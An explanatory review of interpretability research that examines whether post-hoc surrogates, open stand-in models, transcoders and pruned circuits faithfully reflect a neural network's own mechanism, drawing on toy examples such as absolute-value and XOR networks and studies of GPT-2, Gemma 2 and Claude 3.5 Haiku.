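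The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to surrogates of whole models, because an explanation of one decision can be exactly right without reproducing the rest of the model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, define faithful explanations in a way that allows this. If a model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, then "income below 5,000 and aged 20 or under" faithfully explains the refusal of a 19-year-old with that income. The explanation is narrower than the model's rule, but the model does refuse everyone the explanation covers. Writing such an explanation requires access to the rule, which a surrogate that only imitates outputs doesn't have.

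Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates by comparing them to idealised models in science, which misrepresent the things they describe but still help people understand them. For instance, a physicist can learn a lot about motion by ignoring friction. Fleisher argues that a surrogate can likewise provide understanding without having perfect fidelity or running a similar algorithm.

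The analogy works only if people know what the surrogate distorts. A physicist who ignores friction knows what is missing and roughly when it matters. In the loan example, the surrogate has replaced the network's only reason with a different one, and the 96% agreement does not reveal this. Some defenders accept a similar condition. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says that users must stay aware of where and how an explanation departs from the model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also denies that science requires strict fidelity to the truth, but wants a way to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

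*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes a more practical case. It points out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. It also cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw highlighted regions of the X-ray. This benefit isn't evidence of faithfulness, since Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights would improve decisions too. The paper cites a more relevant study, which found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. That is hard to do while looking at the wrong inputs. Other studies it describes found that explanations increased people's overreliance on AI or made their joint performance worse.

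*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) applies the same objection to models designed to be interpretable. Researchers have often found that these models' explanations are unfaithful too, and the paper gives attention as an example. This is a good reason to test any model called interpretable, but it is a weaker argument against Rudin's three rules, because those rules are the entire computation, while attention weights are one step in a longer one.

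### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In the loan example, agreement collapsed when the correlation between the two features disappeared. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem in real networks. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unclosed bracket. The training strings were nested at most 10 deep. The trained models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

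The first layer appeared to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and the head in the second layer used this depth to attend to the right bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified that head's queries and keys, either by keeping only the directions in which they varied most or by replacing each vector with the closest of a few typical ones. Researchers often simplify vectors in these ways to plot and interpret them, but Friedman and colleagues also ran the simplified model and compared it with the original.

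The simplified model, whose queries and keys had only four dimensions, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer information that the original used on harder strings.

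Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different simplification, which gave all of the head's attention to the position with the highest weight. The simplified model matched the original well on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In some of those cases, the original attended most to the correct bracket but answered wrongly because it also attended to other brackets. Someone who looked only at the most attended bracket would have expected the original to answer correctly.

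Friedman and colleagues repeated the first experiment on larger transformers that predicted the next character in Java code, simplifying one head at a time. The original and simplified models agreed less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy such names, reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so not every kind of unfamiliar input reduces agreement. They suggest that human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

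Fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce these gaps but not necessarily remove them, because methods that keep the largest variations can discard a feature that varies little yet matters a lot on unfamiliar inputs. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several at once could increase the differences.

### Matching the network is not the same as fitting the data

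A surrogate can match a network well and still fit the real data badly. This is a different problem from getting the network's mechanism wrong. Eshbaugh gives an example using medical insurance costs. The table shows R squared, the share of variation that each model reproduces.

| Model | R squared with the network | R squared with actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
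| Linear model trained on actual costs | – | 0.78 |

Eshbaugh attributes the surrogate's low score on actual costs to the nonlinear patterns it misses. Missing those patterns can explain only part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.67, because the ordinary linear model misses them too and still reaches 0.78. The rest of the gap, from 0.78 to 0.67, must come from copying the network's errors.

A short calculation suggests that this gap is surprisingly large. Let *y* be the actual costs, *f* the network's predictions and *P* the operation of finding the best linear fit. If both linear models are best fits on the same cases, then

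$$R^2_{\text{linear}}-R^2_{\text{surrogate}}=\frac{\|P(y-f)\|^2}{\|y-\bar y\|^2}$$

The right-hand side is the part of the network's error that follows a linear trend, as a share of the total variation in costs. Here it would be 0.11, although the network's total error is only 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R squared from 0.87 to 0.98. An improvement that large seems implausible, so the exact size of the gap may partly reflect how Eshbaugh fitted the models or which cases he used to score them. The distinction between the two kinds of fit doesn't depend on the gap's exact size.

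Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that range and among the 10% with the highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range but better at the top, because the network was less accurate outside its training range.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds that a faithful explanation can show what a reliable model relies on, but neither reliability nor faithfulness shows that the model makes its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes in the world. Even a perfect explanation of the insurance network would not establish why some people have higher medical costs.

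### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't inspect the internals of its commercial models, so they study open ones and hope the findings carry over. The open model acts as a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the commercial one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests whether findings carry over between models, using eleven from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It leaves out Claude and GPT-5, which don't give users the probabilities the tests need.

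Their main data set was BoolQ, which pairs passages with true-or-false questions. They used 3,270 of these pairs. They measured each model's answer by its log-odds:

$$\ell=\ln P(\text{true})-\ln P(\text{false})$$

A positive number means the model favours "true", and a larger one means it is more confident. They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, including the instructions and the question as well as the passage. The change in log-odds is that sentence's attribution. For example, if removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 6 to 1, its attribution is 5.

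Chlenski and colleagues compared pairs of models at four levels, using the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. A value of 1 means that one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly after rescaling. The table gives medians over the pairs.

| Level | Comparison | Models needed | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds in both models | Any | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effects of removing each sentence in both models | Any | 0.451 |
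| Mechanistic | Average attention to each sentence in both models | Both open | 0.904 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention and the other's attributions | First one open | 0.002 |

For all 55 pairs, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered median agreement on attributions to 0.168. Random variation between runs does not explain this drop, because the open models, which give identical results every time, showed almost the same drop.

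To interpret the figure of 0.451, Chlenski and colleagues estimated the highest and lowest agreement one could expect. Commercial models vary a little between runs, but even the noisiest pair could have reached about 0.91. For the lowest value, they shuffled the attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. Agreement was still 0.175, because removing the question affects every model in a similar way. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. The models therefore share some of their evidence, but far from all of it.

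### Holding the correct answer fixed

Most of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 disappears among questions with the same correct answer, so the gap is weak evidence that models agree on answers much more than on reasons.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
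| Both models correctly answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models correctly answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Suppose, for example, that two models' log-odds average 10 when the correct answer is "true" and −10 when it is "false", and that both answers are equally common. Each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 5, and the variations in the two models are unrelated. The squared correlation over all questions is then (100/125)², or 0.64, but it is zero among questions with the same correct answer. The overall correlation comes entirely from both models tending to favor the correct answer, since their confidence in it varies independently.

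An attribution is a difference between two log-odds from the same question, so this large separation between "true" and "false" mostly cancels out. The two kinds of agreement are therefore on different scales, and subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how often models are right for different reasons. In the last two rows, the models' attributions agree more than their confidence does, but this comparison is selective because those rows include only questions that both models got right.

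Agreement on attributions is moderate however one selects the questions. Agreement on predictions can still help in choosing a surrogate. Ranking the 55 pairs by agreement on predictions gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A model that predicts the target's answers well is likely to be a better guide to the inputs the target relies on than one that predicts them badly, but it may still not be a good one.

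### Models share attention patterns but not the effects of inputs

The open models attended to nearly the same sentences. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions did not resemble any other model's, distributed its attention much like the larger ones. But one model's average attention explained a median of only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions, and 4.2% for the best pair.

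This is partly because attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can push an answer either way. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effect, average attention explained about 20% of the variation. Some of that came from the question, which gets a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. For passage sentences alone, attention explained about 14%, or 11% after allowing for sentence length.

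Geometry offers another way to look at the mismatch. A language model computes its log-odds from a final vector, and only movement along one direction, *v*, changes them. If removing a sentence moves the final vector by Δ*z*, then

$$\Delta\ell=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the movement and *v*. A large movement at right angles to *v* leaves the answer unchanged. The open models agreed well on the size of the movement (0.843) but poorly on cos θ (0.201). Much of the agreement on size came from the instructions, whose removal moves every model's vector a lot. On passage sentences it was 0.599.

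These results are strong evidence against using similar attention as a sign that two models rely on the same inputs. Attention weights may still contain useful information that the study missed, because it combined all the heads by averaging, taking the maximum or using rollout. It didn't try learning which heads to trust, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues did to predict the effects of ablations well.

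### Removing sentences is an imperfect standard

All the attribution scores depend on removing one sentence at a time, which can make models seem more or less alike than they are. If a passage states the same fact twice, removing either statement may have no effect, so two models that rely on different statements would look alike. Models that use the same evidence might also look different because they react differently to a passage that no longer makes sense without the missing sentence. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that judging one explanation method by its agreement with another assumes that one of them is nearly ideal, which is not true of removing sentences.

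Chlenski and colleagues also rewrote the instructions without removing any evidence, using a harder set of questions about whether one text follows from another, and recorded how each prediction shifted. Average agreement on predictions rose from 0.385 to 0.480 with the new instructions, but agreement on the shifts was only 0.092. Low agreement can therefore occur even when prompts are complete, although changing the instructions tests how models respond to wording, not which evidence they use.

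An open model predicts which sentence a closed model relies on better for some questions than for others. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Within that top third, a random choice would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help identify these questions, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

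This screening method mostly selects questions that Qwen answers "true". A passage usually supports a "true" answer in one sentence, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which no single removal can reveal. The method is also less useful for studying a commercial model's mistakes. Chlenski and colleagues found that Qwen can be used to explain another model's errors only when it makes the same ones, and auditors who can't see inside the commercial model will often be most interested in the errors Qwen doesn't make.

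## Can a replacement part match a network's outputs by a different computation?

A replacement part can match a network's outputs by a different computation. Researchers have shown this in two toy problems where they knew the correct computation exactly. There are signs that it also happens in real language models, but these signs are harder to interpret because nobody knows those models' true computation.

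### What a transcoder does

The replacements in question are transcoders, which stand in for a transformer's feed-forward layers. Researchers want to replace these layers because each of their units, called neurons, often responds to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder as

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

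Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of *z* is the activity of one feature. A row of *W*_enc, the feature's encoder vector, determines what the feature responds to. A column of *W*_dec, its decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the output when it is active. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

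where MLP(*x*) is the real layer's output. The first term rewards the transcoder for copying that output. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one token. Neither term rewards the transcoder for computing the output in the same way as the layer.

The features are often interpretable. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of a transcoder for Pythia-410M, a small language model, they found a clear pattern in 41. One feature in GPT-2 small responded most strongly to fragments of Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

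An earlier feature directly contributes its activity times a fixed number to a later feature at the same token. That number is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any text. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the number is a property of the surrogate and describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the real layer. The method gives no limit on how much the approximation error distorts the connections.

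Olah admits he underestimated the risk in this approach. Sparse autoencoders, which came before transcoders, only describe what a vector contains. A transcoder is also meant to describe how a layer computes its output, and it can get this wrong even if every feature is readable.

### The replacement model used in circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of feed-forward layer *ℓ* is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to *ℓ*:

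$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where *a^ℓ′* lists the activities of the features that read from layer *ℓ′*. This design suits networks in which several layers strengthen the same concept in turn, because one feature can represent the whole chain. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

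They then built two kinds of replacement model. One runs on any text, while the other, called the local replacement model, works for a single prompt.

| | General replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | Transcoder features | Transcoder features, plus a correction for everything they miss |
| Attention weights | Computed as usual | Copied from the original model's run |
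| Scaling factors in normalisation steps | Computed as usual | Copied from the original model's run |
| Agreement with the original | Same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts | Exact |

The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases.

The local model's perfect agreement is not evidence that its features are right. The agreement would be perfect even if the transcoder's features never became active, because the corrections would supply the layers' entire outputs.

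Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each token and feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When a request to write malware contained words with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

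Copying the attention weights leaves another gap. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" in the earlier sentence led to the answer "Sally". It does not show the likely reason a head looked there, which is that "Sally" had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label beside 1945 but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. (The programs of Hayes and colleagues have the opposite gap, since they replace the attention weights and keep everything else.)

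### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy problem involves a single layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of 0.8, the first neuron gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. For −0.8, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.8. Olah trained transcoders on this layer using inputs in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoders easily learned the two-neuron solution.

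Olah then made one particular input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With 5% of the data repeated, the transcoder learned a new feature:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

This feature recognises *p* and outputs *p*. (Here λ is a learned weight, not the sparsity setting.) The features for the first three numbers also changed so that they stayed inactive on *p*. The original layer treats *p* like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised *p* when the layer had not.

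Sparsity makes memorising worthwhile because the correct solution needs three active features for *p*, one for each 1, while memorising *p* needs only one. This saves two active features each time *p* is repeated. Olah found that memorising features appeared only when the data contained a repeated input and the training rewarded sparsity, and that the product of the two determined how strong the effect was.

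The difference appears close to *p*. Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2, and the features for individual numbers stay inactive. On *p*, the memorising feature's activity is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the correct output. If the first number falls to 0.9, the correct output begins (0.9, 1, 1). But the feature's activity also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), wrongly changing the second and third numbers.

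Language models memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. A feature that responds to only one passage therefore does not show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Jacobian matching

Olah proposes training a transcoder to match how the layer responds to small changes, as well as its outputs. A table called the Jacobian contains these responses: each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. For the first three numbers at *p*, the two Jacobians are

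$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorising}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorising version, each output depends on all three. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The subscript *F* means squaring every entry of the difference and adding the results. In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6, even though the two versions give identical outputs on *p*.

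Large layers have Jacobians with millions of entries, so computing the full penalty would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector *v* and compares the results. With suitable scaling, the squared difference equals the full penalty on average and takes little computation.

In the toy problem, this removed the memorising feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah notes that a transcoder can get around this method by creating features with large weights that are barely active, because these change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah also says a perfect match may be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small side effects of this sharing, which a readable explanation should leave out. Olah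 calls the investigation very preliminary.

### Do transcoders find a network's own units?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a more realistic network. They trained a five-layer language model on simple stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder on one of these layers, with the same width and sparsity, so it could have copied the layer's neurons exactly.

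The transcoder reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly, with a normalised squared error of only 0.01, but it did not recover all of the layer's units. When Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar decoder vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. The average similarity gives every neuron equal weight, so rarely active neurons, which contribute little to the error, may partly explain why the transcoder's similarity was well below 1 despite its small error.

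Ordinary language models have no known correct features to check a transcoder against, but researchers can train the same transcoder twice from different random starting values and compare the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of the roughly 256,000 features in a transcoder, only about 20,400 had a close match in the second run, and these accounted for 20% of all feature activity. More than half of the matched features closely resembled single neurons. The data and the training objective therefore leave most features undetermined, which makes it hard to argue that each one is part of the model's mechanism.

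In the same layer, the cosine similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's was about 0.3. Features that resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of this similarity, and the other features together reached only about 0.05. A sparse replacement cannot reach 1 because the real layer uses many more units at once, but in late layers, keeping only the real layer's most active neurons generally did as well as the transcoder or better. Most of the transcoder's features therefore do little to explain how the layer responds to small changes in its input, though some may still describe concepts that the model spreads over many neurons.

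### Two steps replaced by one

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in another way, by skipping a step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network they built by hand. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

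$$\begin{aligned}e&=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* is 1. If it is the other way round, *f* is 1. The sum *e* + *f* is therefore 1 when the first XOR is true and 0 otherwise, and *g* + *h* does the same for the second. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

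$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values directly to both layers' outputs. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

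The transcoder replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Its circuit shows the inputs determining *i* directly, but in the real network *i* depends on *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. An ordinary transcoder, trained separately for each layer's output, also reproduced everything perfectly, but its second-layer features took those four intermediate values as inputs.

A simplified one-step version shows how such a replacement could fail on unfamiliar inputs. The feature ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) is active for only one of the 16 inputs, and three similar features cover the other true cases. The four features sum to the correct *i* for every permitted input. The last row of the table uses an input of 2, which neither version was designed for.

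| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *e* + *f* | *g* + *h* | *i* in two steps | *i* in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Why extra decoders are almost free

Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective encourages this kind of shortcut. Once a first-layer feature is active, it can write to later layers at little or no extra cost, whereas a second-layer feature would add to the sparsity penalty. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors cost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does take decoder vectors into account:

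$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

But the penalty joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end and measures the length of the result. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, and nine have a joint length of only 3. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, extra decoders add even less to the penalty. Suppose a feature with one decoder vector has a value of 2 inside the tanh, and leave out the overall factor λ.

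| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | 0.964 |
| One feature that writes to two layers | 0.993 |
| Two features that write to one layer each | 1.928 |

Writing to a second layer costs 0.029, while adding a second feature costs 0.964.

Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that nine vectors of length 1 would count as 9 instead of 3. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how feature activity was spread across layers. This may be because the tanh penalty levels off. In the example above, adding the lengths separately would raise the value inside the tanh to 4, but the penalty would still be only 0.999. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

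Skipping steps can also improve an attribution graph's replacement score, the share of influence that reaches the answer from the input tokens without passing through an error node. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence along a two-step path would avoid error nodes, but only 41% would along a four-step path. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for separate transcoders. In one example graph, the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the separate ones. Completeness, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features, was almost the same for both (0.80 and 0.78).

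Researchers still use these scores to compare designs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that its method, which lets the number of active features vary between layers, had the highest replacement and completeness scores of four designs over 100 prompts. The higher scores show that the method's features account for more of the graph, but not that the original model uses the same features or steps.

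### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

In real language models, Lange and colleagues could only test predictions of their theory. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and, under otherwise similar conditions, a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the separate transcoders had about the same number in every layer.

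They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with existing transcoders of both kinds. The prompts (the study gives their number as both 45 and 60) included memorised texts, hand-written examples and sentences from the internet. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders it built up steadily through the network.

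The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of these models. A cross-layer transcoder that worked as intended would also shift activity to early layers, because if ten layers strengthen the same concept, the transcoder should represent it once, where it first appears. The shift is therefore consistent with either skipped steps or the removal of genuine repetition.

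Lange and colleagues studied why Gemma 2 predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT licence, a standard software licence. The separate transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one for words about selling and one for present-tense verbs in lists. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group. Its graph connected the prediction mainly to the earliest layers, which suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

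The verb features also became active in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 represents something general about verb forms at that point, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. It does not show that the rest of the graph built from separate transcoders is correct. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might really use a lookup table, and that the intermediate steps in that graph might be artefacts of the transcoders.

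Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar case. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other across layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. They say the cross-layer mechanism is unfaithful if the features in the original model also strengthen each other.

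Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are not faithful. However, a feature that summarises work done by several layers should not be expected to resemble a single neuron in one of them.

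### Two reasons to worry less

Olah offers one reason to think that a transcoder's computation cannot differ too much from the network's. Each transcoder must predict the network's true internal state after a single simple step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every operation would probably have to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that matching every layer's output and training on varied data will reduce the differences in computation.

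This constraint is much stronger than matching only the final answer, but it did not prevent the memorising feature, and it is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. Matching the network's intermediate states does not show that each one caused the next. In the XOR example, the replacement matched the network's state after both layers, but it computed the second layer's output from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's results. A program could also reproduce every intermediate state of a sorting algorithm by using the original list to look each one up.

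The second reason is that a different mechanism may not matter unless it leads to wrong predictions. One reader of the study argued that researchers should care about unfaithful circuits only if they mispredict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test of this. Lange and colleagues agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but replied that two methods can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Another reader asked why the difference matters when a single layer could solve the XOR problem. Lange and colleagues answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved it.

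The right standard depends on what people want to know. If they want to predict a model's answers, it is reasonable to judge a replacement part by its outputs and ignore any mechanism that never changes an answer. But someone who wants to know whether the model works out a sum or recalls the result is asking about the mechanism, so it can't be ignored.

### Good layers do not guarantee a good replacement model

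Transcoders that closely match each layer's outputs may still not preserve the whole model's behaviour. Small errors can accumulate, because in a full replacement model every transcoder after the first works with vectors that earlier errors have altered. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, therefore evaluates them individually and also together, by replacing 32 feed-forward layers at once and generating complete images.

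The opposite can also happen. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned layers, with their trained correction, reconstructed the original layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better. Adding more corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

One response is to train replacements on the model's final predictions instead of on each layer's output. This removes the incentive to copy irrelevant detail, but it also gives the replacement more freedom to reach the right answer by a different computation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sparse autoencoders trained only on final outputs preserved predictions better, but their features varied between training runs and they routed the computation differently.

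*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three ways of testing a set of transcoders. The first replaces every feed-forward layer but gives each transcoder the original model's vectors as input. The second also replaces every layer but lets earlier errors affect later inputs. The third replaces one layer at a time. If the transcoders computed exactly what the layers do, all three tests would give similar results, so a large difference is a warning. Similar results are weaker evidence that the computations are the same, because the one-step replacement for the XOR network makes no errors on the 16 permitted inputs and would therefore pass all three tests.

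## Which tests can tell a model's own mechanism from an imitation?

The best tests change something inside the network and check whether its output changes as an explanation predicts. They can expose many imitations that match the network's outputs perfectly. But an explanation can pass them for the wrong reasons, and no current test shows that an explanation is the only correct one.

### Trivial surrogates and separating inputs

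The easiest check, described earlier, is to compare a surrogate with deleting the part it replaces or substituting a fixed average. This identifies parts that the network doesn't need, like many of the GPT-2 heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced. But a surrogate that beats deletion may still produce its useful output through a different mechanism from the original part's.

A more demanding test uses inputs for which two explanations predict different answers. It can expose a program that follows the wrong cue, but it cannot rule out a rival that nobody has thought of or one that gives the same answer as the model on every input.

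### Readable circuits that were not the model's own

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that their circuits would be easier to understand. An algorithm then pruned each model to the few nodes (single entries of its internal vectors) needed for a narrow task.

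Another researcher replicated this work in 2026. The weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models with the same performance, and these circuits looked readable. But four further experiments suggested that the circuits were unfaithful.

In the first, the original task was to continue a short clause about a named person with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer a probability of about 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is mildly reassuring, but the result shows that pruning can create a behaviour as well as find one.

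In the second experiment, one head attended strongly to the name in the original model but uniformly in the pruned circuit, which contained none of that head's query or key nodes. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. It therefore doesn't show how the original head located the name.

In the third, nodes had different roles before and after pruning. One node in a pruned model detected the gender of the first name in a sentence and adjusted the pronoun to match. In the original model, that node's activity at the final token did not depend on the first name.

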